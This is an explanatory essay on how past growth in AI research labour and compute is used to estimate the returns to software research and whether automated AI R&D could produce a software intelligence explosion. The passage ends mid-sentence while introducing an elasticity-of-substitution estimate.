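# Past growth in AI research labour and compute, and what speed gains do to estimates drawn from it

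## What past data are asked to show about AI research

AI research is the search for better algorithms, better training data and better ways of training and running AI systems. Until recently, people did almost all of it. Over the past few years, a fairly small group of economists and forecasters has tried to work out what would happen if AI systems did all of it instead. Better software would let the same computers carry out more research, which would improve the software further. These writers ask whether each gain in software would produce enough extra research to make the next gain come sooner. If so, AI progress would accelerate even with no new chips, an outcome they call a software intelligence explosion. If not, software would still improve, but each gain would take longer than the one before.

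The question is less hypothetical than it was. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from the AI company Anthropic on how much of its research and development AI was doing while people supervised only at a high level. In March 2026 the share was 1%, and by August it had reached 26%. That is still far from all of the work, and nobody has yet observed AI improving AI without human involvement.

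Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy version of the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed stock of computers runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The ideas in the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, two researchers need three months for the six and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing. If instead the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second doubling takes a month and a half and the third about five weeks. The waits keep shrinking, and the total never exceeds eight months, however many doublings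 there are.

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The versions differ in whether the next doubling takes more or less than twice as much work as the last one, which matters because the workforce has just doubled.

Forecasters cannot derive that factor from theory, so they look for it in past data. Human researchers have also had to work harder for each successive doubling, and their numbers have grown as software has improved. If the next idea is equally hard to find whoever is looking, forecasters can use the record of human research to measure that difficulty before any lab has automated its research.

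### The Jones model

Most of this work rests on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. He wrote it for whole economies, where it explains how growth could stay roughly constant through the twentieth century while the number of researchers kept rising. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, apply it to software:

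growth rate of A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software. Forecasters usually measure it by the fall in computing power (compute) needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a result that once took 100 units of compute now takes 50, A has doubled. E is research input, which for now we can treat as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ, at most 1, is the parallel penalty. Doubling the number of researchers at a given moment multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, so the pace doubles if λ = 1 and rises by about 41% if λ = 0.5. The pace can less than double because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Evidence on the true value of λ is limited. The exponent β is idea difficulty. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth a given team can achieve by 2^(−β). If β = 0.5, a team that had been improving its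 software by 10% a year would improve it by about 7% a year after one doubling.

Suppose now that A and E have both grown at steady rates, g(A) and g(E). Three lines connect those rates to the exponents:

1. The right-hand side of the equation grows at the rate λ · g(E) − β · g(A).
2. The left-hand side is g(A), which is constant, so λ · g(E) − β · g(A) = 0.
3. Therefore λ/β = g(A)/g(E).

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Under steady growth, cumulative input grows at the same rate as yearly input, so either can be used here. If the number of researchers doubles once while efficiency doubles 1.4 times, r is 1.4. Davidson and Tom Houlden start from this figure, which Epoch AI estimated for computer vision, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*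 (2025).

The growth rates have to be in log points, which measure growth in the natural logarithm. A quantity that doubles every year grows at 0.69 log points a year, and one that triples grows at 1.10. If software triples in a year while research input doubles, dividing the percentage increases, 200% and 100%, gives r = 2, which is wrong. Dividing the log rates, 1.10 and 0.69, gives the correct value of about 1.6, because r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research input.

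The ratio of growth rates determines λ/β but not λ or β individually. For example, λ = 1 with β = 0.71 fits a history of r = 1.4 as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 0.36 does. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, attributes this to the level of technology having no natural units, which means the data can determine only ratios of the exponents. The ratio may be enough for a forecaster who only wants to know whether r is above or below 1 and who expects future workers to resemble past ones.

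The estimates also depend partly on an assumption of steady growth. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that they have little more than an average growth rate for AI software, so they have to assume a constant pace, even though the arrival of reasoning models (systems that work through a problem at length before they answer) may have marked an acceleration. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for fitting Jones's equation, warn that practical difficulties can leave the estimates highly uncertain or unreliable.

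### When AI supplies the labour

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software progress feeds back into research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E = c · A, where c is the amount of computing hardware. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it, so four times the chips with software three times as efficient makes twelve times the effective compute. Substituting c · A for E in Jones's equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β).

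Whether growth speeds up or slows then depends on the sign of λ − β. If r is above 1, λ exceeds β and growth speeds up as software improves. Taken literally, the equation then implies that A becomes infinite in finite time. If r is exactly 1, the extra labour and the extra difficulty cancel and growth continues at a constant rate. If r is below 1, growth slows.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with calculations that start from a software doubling time of one month and ignore the parallel penalty. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r = 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, so the next three take 19, 12 and under 8 days. Progress can be substantial even when r is below 1, since software in the r = 0.7 case still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. r also cannot stay above 1 forever, because it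 has to fall to zero as software nears whatever physical limits exist.

In this simple case, the parallel penalty does not change the threshold, but it does affect how quickly doubling times shrink or lengthen on either side of it. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last if λ is 1, and about 16% longer if λ is 0.5.

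Published central estimates of r for software range from about 0.8 to 4, on both sides of 1, so modest changes in what is counted matter a great deal. One such change is in the meaning of A, which the loop needs to be research labour per unit of compute, whereas much of the historical data records how little compute developers needed to train a system to a given standard. For this reason, researchers at Epoch AI say that r = 1 does not always have its full significance as a threshold in their own estimates. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when the same compute can run twice as many copies of an AI, and they convert gains in ability or thinking speed into the number of extra copies that would have been equally useful. They admit that this conversion is speculative. It is also unclear what the measured gains consist of. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver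 of AI progress*, most of them might come from better data, and much of the rest from a few changes that help mainly at large scale.

### Research compute as a second input

Researchers also need machines on which to test their ideas. Research compute, K, is the computing power that goes into experiments, as distinct from final training runs and from serving customers. Write N for research labour, the number of people or AI copies doing the work. The usual way of combining the two is a weighted product, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form:

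E = K^p · N^(1−p)

The compute weight p is the percentage rise in research input that comes from a 1% rise in research compute. The growth rate of E is then a weighted average, p · g(K) + (1 − p) · g(N).

Compute enters the argument twice, and both times it makes an explosion look less likely. In an invented example, software triples in a year while researchers double and research compute quadruples. A forecaster who counts only researchers gets r = 1.6. If compute is also counted, with p = 0.5, research input grows by 1.04 log points and r falls to 1.06, because part of the progress is attributed to compute. In the future scenario, AI labour grows with A while the stock of chips stays fixed. Only the labour part of E then rises, so acceleration requires (1 − p) · r > 1 instead of r > 1. Here the product is 0.53, well below the threshold, whereas the forecaster who counted only researchers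 got a value well above it from the same data.

Ho and Whitfill apply this correction with a compute weight of about two-thirds, which divides their estimates by three and puts all of them below 1. Davidson and Houlden build the factor (1 − p) into their version of r, so their threshold stays at 1. Anyone comparing published figures has to check whether they already include this factor.

The Cobb-Douglas form is a middle case. It assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute, though at a steadily worsening rate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the alternatives. If labour replaces compute more easily than that, the penalty disappears and the condition goes back to r > 1. If it replaces compute less easily, software alone can produce an explosion only when β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as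 software improves. A constant team of human researchers would then set off an explosion too, even without automation.

### More people in the past, different workers in the future

Ho and Whitfill have a more basic worry that Jones's equation is being applied far outside the conditions it was built for. He built it for economies whose inputs and outputs grow by a few percent a year, but in the scenario at issue, inputs grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how much research can be done in parallel. It therefore implies that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress at once, even though experiments would still take time to finish and some discoveries depend on others being made first.

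Jones's equation also assumes that enough weak researchers can always match one strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model in which A is efficiency describes a "labour explosion", meaning a growing number of equally clever workers, but does not model an explosion of intelligence itself.

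If λ is below 1, a change in researchers' speed affects progress more than a proportionally equal change in their number. Chan and colleagues invite readers to imagine today's human researchers ten times fewer or ten times slower, and expect progress to slow dramatically either way. With λ at 0.5 and compute left aside, a tenth of the researchers would still deliver about a third of the pace, since a smaller team duplicates less work, while a full team working at a tenth of the speed would deliver a tenth. Davidson and Houlden draw the same distinction for an increase. They suppose that 30 AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, replace each human researcher. On their assumptions (λ = 0.6, and half the weight on compute), the thirtyfold increase in numbers multiplies the pace of software progress by 2.8 and the thirtyfold increase in speed multiplies it by 5.5, about 15 in all.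 Treating the whole change as a 900-fold increase in headcount would have given less than 8.

Past growth in AI research labour came almost entirely from hiring more people to work in parallel, all thinking at human speed. In an automated lab, workers would also become faster and better, and their experiments would need less compute as algorithms improved. Forecasters therefore estimate r from human workers and apply it to AI workers. If doubling speed contributes more to research than doubling headcount, a process with r = 0.9 measured on headcount might still accelerate once AI took over. The correction for speed could be large enough to determine whether research would accelerate, but it depends on λ, which the ratio of growth rates does not determine.

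## How growth in research labour is counted

To estimate r, forecasters need to know how fast research labour has grown. Nobody publishes a yearly census of AI researchers, so forecasters have used research budgets, published papers and staff counts at AI companies. Their growth rates range from about 0.2 log points a year, at which the workforce grows by about a fifth annually, to about 1.2, at which it more than triples.

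Input growth is the denominator of r, so slower measured growth gives a higher r. Leaving compute aside, if software improves by 1 log point a year, labour growth of 0.5 gives r = 2 and labour growth of 1.25 gives r = 0.8. An error in the labour count affects r only if its size relative to the total changes over time. Including a company's cooks and lawyers, for example, doesn't affect r if they make up the same share of the total every year.

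Ideally, forecasters would count effective researchers, meaning a headcount adjusted for how much each person contributes. If two people in a team of ten each do the work of three ordinary colleagues, the team has 14 effective researchers. Nobody can observe contributions directly, so forecasters have to infer them from measures such as pay or publications.

### Research spending divided by a wage

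Economists who study research in general usually start from budgets. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, divides each year's research spending by that year's typical wage for a highly educated worker, which gives the number of such workers the budget could have hired. A scientist who earns three times the typical wage because she is three times as productive counts as three effective researchers. By this measure, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, an increase of roughly 7% a year.

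AI research labour has grown far faster than that. The method also suits AI badly, because AI companies spend most of their research money on compute (Ho and Whitfill guess between 59% and 75%). Suppose a laboratory spends $200 million on compute and $100 million on staff who earn $500,000 each. It employs 200 people, but dividing its whole budget by the wage gives 600. Suppose compute spending then grows 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold in a year, close to the rates Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI, with pay unchanged. The method now gives about 1,940 effective researchers, which is growth of 1.17 log points, against 0.85 for the staff.

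The higher figure is defensible as a single measure of labour and compute together. But a forecaster who also adds compute as a separate input counts it twice and gets an estimate of r that is too low.

Using only the payroll avoids this, but the estimate then depends on which wage the forecaster divides by. AI researchers' pay may rise because companies are bidding for the same people, without those people getting any better at research. Dividing by the general graduate wage would count those raises as growth in the workforce, which again pushes r down. Dividing by AI researchers' own average pay gives back the headcount, with no adjustment for quality.

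### Papers and authors

Publications are public and go back decades, so they are better than budgets for measuring research labour across a whole field. In the survey of methods that Epoch AI summarises, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho counted how many different people had published relevant work in each of four areas of software, including computer vision and reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error). They had better records for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change, so they counted tests instead. The number of tests tracks work done more closely than the number of authors would, but each test requires computer time as well as somebody's idea, so the count partly measures compute.

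Ho and Whitfill counted papers instead of authors, because more productive researchers tend to publish more. They took their data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue that tags academic papers with subject codes. For language models they used the codes for natural language processing and deep learning, and for computer vision they used the codes for computer vision and deep learning.

Their results give a rough idea of how fast these counts grew. Tadepalli lists their central estimates of r as 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Language-model software has improved by about 1.0 to 1.1 log points a year and vision software by about 0.92. Dividing these rates by r implies that research input grew by 0.5 to 0.6 log points a year for language models and about 0.7 for vision. These figures are approximate because a fitted r also reflects the assumptions behind the fit.

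Ideas often cross between the fields that subject codes separate. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, a shortcut that lets information skip a layer of a neural network. It owes a great deal to work in computer vision, and the Transformer, the design behind most language models, depends on it. A count of language papers leaves that work out. Adding every vision paper would bring in a lot of research that did nothing for language models, and it is hard to see where to draw the line.

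The labels also change. Researchers who moved into deep learning from older methods appear in these counts as new arrivals, although many had worked on the same problems for years. This probably overstates growth in the years when deep learning was taking over, and so understates r. Secrecy has the opposite effect. AI companies employ many people who train models and never write papers, and keep some of their most valuable methods secret. As more of the work goes unpublished, the number of papers grows more slowly than the research effort, and r comes out too high.

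### Laboratory headcount

A staff count includes people who never publish. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3 times a year (0.85 log points) after the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Tadepalli, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives headcount growth across AI laboratories of roughly 140% a year (0.88 log points) since ChatGPT's release.

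These two numbers agree closely, but that is weak confirmation, since OpenAI is one of the laboratories and both sets of counts come largely from the same few public reports. Davidson and colleagues also put growth in the number of software researchers at 110% a year. Tadepalli points out that they derived this figure from the rest of their model and did not measure it.

More recent counts show fast hiring has continued. The Information reported that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year. By March 2026 it had 4,500 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times story relayed by The Indian Express in *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Reuters could not verify the story. If the numbers are right, OpenAI's staff grew by about 0.81 log points a year from February 2023 to March 2026, and the plan implies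 slightly slower growth for the rest of 2026.

Anthropic has grown faster from a smaller start. The Information reported that it grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023. It had about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Its headcount has therefore grown by 1.1 log points a year since the start of 2023, which is a tripling every year, and by just under 1.0 a year over the last 21 months of that period.

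Older laboratories have grown much more slowly. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives yearly growth factors of 2 for OpenAI, 2.4 for Anthropic and 1.4 for Google DeepMind. An estimate therefore depends on which companies a forecaster includes and how the forecaster combines them. If a start-up with 500 people doubles while an established laboratory with 2,500 grows 1.4-fold, the average of the two growth factors is 1.7. Their combined staff, however, grows from 3,000 to 4,500, a factor of only 1.5, because most of the people work at the slower-growing laboratory. Tadepalli mentions a much lower figure for research and engineering staff across the whole sector, about 23% a year or 0.21 log points, but gives no source for it.

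The records are thin. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's database had 51 staff counts for all the companies and years it covers, taken from company statements and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, which documents the database, warns that the counts do not all measure the same thing. The figures for OpenAI include many people in support roles, while people who do the same jobs for Google DeepMind may work elsewhere in Google and not be counted as AI staff. Epoch AI also notes that the dates are uncertain, since a number printed on one day may be months old. If OpenAI's 4,500 was already three months out of date when the newspaper printed it, the company's growth since February 2023 was 0.88 log points a year instead of 0.81. An error of that size is serious for a forecaster trying to tell an r of 1.0 from an r of 1.1.

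### Staff who do no research

A company's headcount includes salespeople, accountants and lawyers. Counting them distorts the estimated growth rate of research labour only if their share of the staff changes, which is likely once a young company has products to sell. In a review of job advertisements, Epoch AI found open sales roles at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, whereas Google DeepMind can rely on Google's existing sales organisation. According to the Financial Times story, OpenAI's 2026 hires are spread across product development, engineering, research and sales, with extra recruitment of specialists who help business customers use its tools.

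Hiring plans don't show what share of existing staff does research, but a hypothetical example illustrates the size of the effect. If researchers fell from 60% to 45% of a laboratory's staff over three years while total staff grew by 0.85 log points a year, the number of researchers grew by about 0.75 log points a year. The correct r would then be about 13% higher than the one calculated from total staff. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements, which may provide better data, though little about the years before the archive began.

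Epoch AI tries to count full-time, permanent employees and leaves out part-time contractors who produce training data. Headcounts also leave out the part of the staff's work that AI tools have taken over since about 2024.

### Falling average quality

Even an accurate count of researchers doesn't measure how good they are. In January 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the number of people working on language model capabilities had been roughly tripling each year. He thought their average quality had been falling, and that quality-adjusted labour had grown by a factor of perhaps 2 each year. In log points, this adjustment lowers annual growth from 1.10 to 0.69, so any r calculated from the adjusted figure is about 60% higher than one calculated from the raw count.

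Quality might fall because rapid hiring raises the share of newcomers. A company that triples its staff in a year ends the year with two newcomers for every original employee. If a newcomer does half as much useful research as an experienced colleague, the company has three times as many people but only twice as many effective researchers, which matches Greenblatt's discount.

But inexperience can't produce that discount every year. If a company with one researcher hires two newcomers who each count as half, it has two effective researchers. By the following year, those newcomers have learned the job, so the company has three experienced researchers. It then hires six more who each count as half, for a total of six effective researchers. Effective labour doubled in the first year and tripled in the second, while headcount tripled in both. A steady inflow of beginners makes effective labour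 smaller than headcount, but it doesn't keep lowering the growth rate.

For the discount to hold year after year, each new group of recruits has to be permanently weaker than the last. This might well happen at a company that has already hired the best people. But under Greenblatt's figures, average researcher quality would have to fall by a third every year, to about 30% of its original level after three years. That seems steep for an industry whose pay and prestige have been attracting strong people from other fields. His discount is a judgement that isn't based on measurements of researchers' output, and if it is too large, r comes out too high.

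Greenblatt then reduced labour growth further, to about 1.6 times a year, to account for the parallel penalty (people getting in each other's way). In the standard model, λ already accounts for this penalty, so a forecaster who estimates r = λ/β should adjust the labour count for quality but not for the parallel penalty.

### Ideas from outside the laboratory

A laboratory's software also improves through the work of people it doesn't employ. Economists call such benefits spillovers. For example, OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer, which researchers at Google invented, but a count of OpenAI's staff leaves those researchers out.

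Ho and Whitfill think that the number of academic researchers and the compute available to them have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. Including them would therefore slow measured input growth and raise r. Suppose, for illustration, that outside researchers supply a third of the useful research input and that their number grows by 23% (0.21 log points) a year, while a laboratory's own staff grows by 0.85 log points. With those weights, labour grows by 0.64 log points a year, and r rises by a third. Nobody has measured the real share. It could be small, because ideas that work on a university's computers may fail at the scale of a leading company's models, a counterargument that Ho and Whitfill mention.

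Recruitment from universities distorts the count in the same direction. When a laboratory hires a professor whose papers it was already using, its headcount goes up by one, but the world has no more AI researchers than before. The professor may contribute more with access to the laboratory's computers, but the count probably overstates the increase because it treats the professor's earlier contribution as zero.

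Secrecy makes all of this harder to correct, since outsiders cannot trace which ideas a company borrowed. It may also have reduced the spillovers. When companies published most of their methods, each could build on the others' work. If they now publish less, more people have to rediscover what a rival already knows, so useful research input grows more slowly than total headcount, and an r calculated from headcount is too low.

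### The choice of years

Hiring took off when ChatGPT launched, which is also a natural place to start a headcount series. OpenAI had 52 employees in 2016, according to a record in Epoch AI's database. Its headcount grew by only about 0.3 log points a year from then until February 2023, when it had 375 employees, and more than twice as fast over the next three years.

Estimates of software progress often cover different years from the staff counts. Tadepalli uses an estimate for language models from 2012 to 2023. Over that period, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a rate of 0.99 log points a year. Dividing this by OpenAI's hiring rate after ChatGPT gives r of about 1.2. Dividing it by the earlier hiring rate gives more than 3, although one small company does not represent a whole field well. Tadepalli's preferred measure of efficiency covers April 2024 to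 November 2025, but Tadepalli pairs it with staff growth measured largely since late 2022 and acknowledges the mismatch.

The formula for r assumes steady growth. In Jones's model, software progress speeds up only gradually after a sudden increase in the pace of hiring, so the ratio of the two growth rates understates r for a few years, even if both rates cover exactly the same years. Forecasters can reduce this error by using the growth of cumulative research effort, which also responds slowly to a burst of hiring, but this requires staff numbers from well before the burst.

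### How far apart the measures are

The following figures all describe roughly the same period, from the launch of ChatGPT to 2026. Some of the sources give no exact dates.

| What is counted | Period | Growth each year | Log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending at a constant wage, worked example with OpenAI's growth rates | 2022–2025 | 3.2 times | 1.17 |
| Anthropic, all staff | start of 2023 to September 2026 | 3.0 times | 1.10 |
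| People working on language-model capabilities | years before January 2025 | 3 times | 1.10 |
| AI laboratories together, all staff | since November 2022 | 2.4 times | 0.88 |
| OpenAI, all staff | February 2023 to March 2026 | 2.2 times | 0.81 |
| People working on language-model capabilities, adjusted for quality | years before January 2025 | 2 times | 0.69 |
| Google DeepMind, all staff | recent years | 1.4 times | 0.34 |
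| Research and engineering staff across the sector | recent years | 1.23 times | 0.21 |

The table leaves out the paper counts because the software estimates that accompany them mostly cover earlier years. Their growth of 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year would put the paper counts in the lower half of the table.

Tadepalli takes 0.86 as a central value for growth in research input and allows a range from 0.64 to 1.15. The top of the range is Ho and Whitfill's figure for labour and research compute combined. The bottom is as far below the central value as the top is above it on a logarithmic scale. No separate evidence supports the bottom figure, though it happens to match the invented case above in which outsiders supply a third of the research input. With efficiency growing at Tadepalli's central rate of 0.92 log points a year, r is 1.07 at the centre of the range, 0.80 at the top and 1.44 at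 the bottom.

In Tadepalli's simulations, this range accounts for 11% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 45% for the rate of efficiency progress. But the 11% depends on how wide the simulated range is, and the sector-wide figure of 0.21 lies far outside that range. At that rate of input growth, the same efficiency progress would give an r above 4.

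## How growth in research compute is counted

Computing power has grown faster than staff at the leading AI laboratories, so forecasters' choices about compute can change their estimates of r at least as much as their choices about headcount. They need to know how much of a company's compute goes into research and how fast that amount has grown, but there is little public data on either. Forecasters also disagree about what to count as one unit of research compute.

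### What laboratories do with their compute

Research compute, K, includes the compute used to run small tests of new methods, rehearse large training runs (developers call these rehearsals derisking runs), produce artificial training data, and train models that are never released to the public.

Most spending on compute for developing models goes to experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. They estimate shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed such spending when they went public.

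These shares are based on estimates of how many operations went into the final run of each released model. The operations were priced at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, assuming that most training achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's top speed. The shares are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from a single model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.

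Denain and Wu also caution that these are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. If OpenAI's experiments got half as many operations per dollar as its final runs, the final runs would have accounted for about 18% of the operations and 10% of the spending.

OpenAI's own categories suggest a very different split between research and training. The reported figures for 2024 are $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", though Epoch AI finds it unclear what these labels mean. At face value, research received a third as much as training, whereas Denain and Wu estimate that experiments received about nine times as much as final training runs. Both can be right if much of what OpenAI calls training was experimental.

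The newest figures come from Anthropic's stock-market filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. After subtracting that amount and the most that free access to Claude could have cost, the outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. That is about two-thirds of the total, whereas a year earlier the share was about half.

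The filing doesn't separate experiments from final runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports from it that, in a single week of July 2026, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of the company's AI research and development compute, and safety work used about 6%. Compute that runs AI researchers arguably belongs with labour. A forecaster who leaves it in compute (K) and also adds the AI's work to labour (N) counts it twice.

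### Inferring a growth rate

Forecasters usually start from spending. Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's growth at about 3.7 times a year (1.3 log points). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives a lower rate for OpenAI, 3 times a year (1.10 log points), and 4 times (1.39) for Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly triple its 2025 budget, consistent with the lower rate.

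You's rates cover all compute, so they match the growth of research compute only if research keeps a steady share of the total, which it didn't at Anthropic. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's total compute spending grew 3.8-fold. Spending on paying customers grew 2.3-fold, and the remainder, for training, research and internal use, grew 4.9-fold. In log points, the total grew by 1.35 and the remainder by 1.60, so using the total would have underestimated the remainder's growth by a quarter of a log point.

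Spending can also grow at a different rate from the compute it buys, because prices change. If the price of an operation falls by a quarter in a year, a company that triples its budget over that year gets four times as many operations. Compute can also become more expensive. Anthropic states in its filing that the short-term compute it buys when demand exceeds its capacity typically costs more per unit. Spending figures can also omit compute that a company owns. OpenAI owned little AI hardware in 2024, so Epoch AI could treat its cloud bills as covering all its compute, whereas Z.ai's disclosed spending leaves out the machines it owns.

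Counting chips avoids the problem of prices. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's stock of chips from the total power capacity of its data centres, which the company has disclosed. To estimate growth in compute, a forecaster would also need to know how much the chips' operations per watt had increased. If a laboratory doubles its power capacity and its average chip performs 1.5 times as many operations per watt, its compute triples. The same chips also serve customers, so the share used for research still has to be guessed.

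Greenblatt used a single growth rate that covers both bigger budgets and better chips. His best guess was that the hardware used for training had grown about fourfold a year (1.39 log points), and he assumed that research compute had grown in proportion. The advantage is that outsiders can estimate the size of a training run more easily than they can observe experiments. But the ratio of research compute to training compute can change abruptly. OpenAI historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. According to Epoch AI, however, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. A forecaster who inferred OpenAI's research compute from those two models would have recorded a fall, even though the company was rapidly buying more compute.

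### What counts as one unit

Even with perfect records of every operation, growth in research compute can be measured in more than one way. The obvious measure is the total number of operations used in experiments. Another is the number of experiments of a fixed size, such as training runs as large as GPT-2's. The two measures grow at the same rate until better algorithms reduce the number of operations each such run needs.

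Counting experiments near frontier size gives a very different result. Davidson suggests counting an experiment as near-frontier if it uses 1% as much compute as the frontier run, which is a laboratory's largest training run. The reasoning is that a method that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers need tests reasonably close in size to the model they plan to build, and those tests must grow as the planned model grows.

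Suppose a laboratory uses 90% of its development compute for experiments and 10% for its frontier run, roughly as OpenAI did in 2024, and both amounts grow fourfold every year. A fixed-size experiment takes one unit of compute every year.

| Year | Compute for experiments | Frontier run | Fixed-size experiments | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 900 | 900 |
| 1 | 3,600 | 400 | 3,600 | 900 |
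| 2 | 14,400 | 1,600 | 14,400 | 900 |
| 3 | 57,600 | 6,400 | 57,600 | 900 |

After three years, the laboratory can run 64 times as many small experiments but only the same number of near-frontier ones, because each of those now uses 64 units of compute. In log points, the annual growth of the near-frontier count is the growth of experimental compute minus the growth of the frontier run, or 1.39 − 1.39 = 0. If the frontier run had grown fivefold a year, the count would have fallen by a fifth annually. Davidson guesses that the actual count has shrunk a little over the past decade. One critic of his model points out that the compute available for AI experiments rose by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, or roughly 1.4 log points a year. Both could be right, because Davidson is counting near-frontier experiments and the critic is measuring the compute available for all experiments.

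The choice of compute measure can decide whether a forecast predicts acceleration. Suppose software improves by 1 log point a year, staff grow by 0.85, and labour and compute have equal weight. If compute means total operations, research input grows by 1.12 log points and r is 0.89. If it means near-frontier experiments, research input grows by 0.43 and r is 2.35. When the stock of chips is fixed, r must be multiplied by the labour weight of 0.5, which gives 0.45 and 1.18, on opposite sides of the threshold for acceleration.

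Neither extreme seems right. Researchers learn from small experiments and have methods for using the results to predict how a large model will behave. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* includes a factor, x, for this. If researchers can reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth the size of the frontier run, x is 1,000, and the compute for one frontier run is enough for a thousand useful experiments. A constant x raises the number of experiments but not its growth rate. But if researchers got better at extrapolating, so that x doubled every year, the near-frontier count would grow by 0.69 log points a year even in the laboratory above.

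Davidson has suggested a compromise in which the usefulness of an experiment depends partly on its absolute size and partly on its size relative to the frontier:

usefulness = a · log(experiment compute / frontier compute) + b · log(experiment compute)

If b is zero, only an experiment's size relative to the frontier training run matters, so an experiment as large as GPT-2's training run becomes less useful each time frontier runs grow. If a is zero, only absolute size matters, and that experiment is as useful today as it was in 2019. If both are above zero, a laboratory whose experiments grow in proportion to its frontier run gains nothing from the relative-size term but still gains from the absolute-size term.

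Davidson offered this formula as a sketch and gave no values for a and b. The formula describes the usefulness of a single experiment, so a forecaster still has to derive a growth rate for K. One simple way is to set a + b = 1 and treat the formula as the logarithm of useful research compute. If experiments and the frontier run both grow fourfold a year, useful compute then grows by b × 1.39 log points a year. With b = 0.5, that is 0.69 log points, so useful compute doubles every year. Under the growth rates and weights used above, the forecast shows acceleration only if b is below about 0.11, which means the absolute size of an experiment must matter very little.

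### How easily researchers can replace compute

The unit also affects estimates of whether extra researchers can make up for scarce compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute and σ = 1, the company uses ten times as much compute per worker and divides its budget as before. With σ = 2, it uses a hundred times as much, and compute's share of the budget rises. With σ = 0.5, it uses about three times as much, and compute's share falls. Labour and compute are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

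Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They took staff numbers from the data company PitchBook. Wages came from company accounts where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the cloud rental rates of the chips that each company was probably using in each year. They then fitted this equation, with a separate constant for each company:

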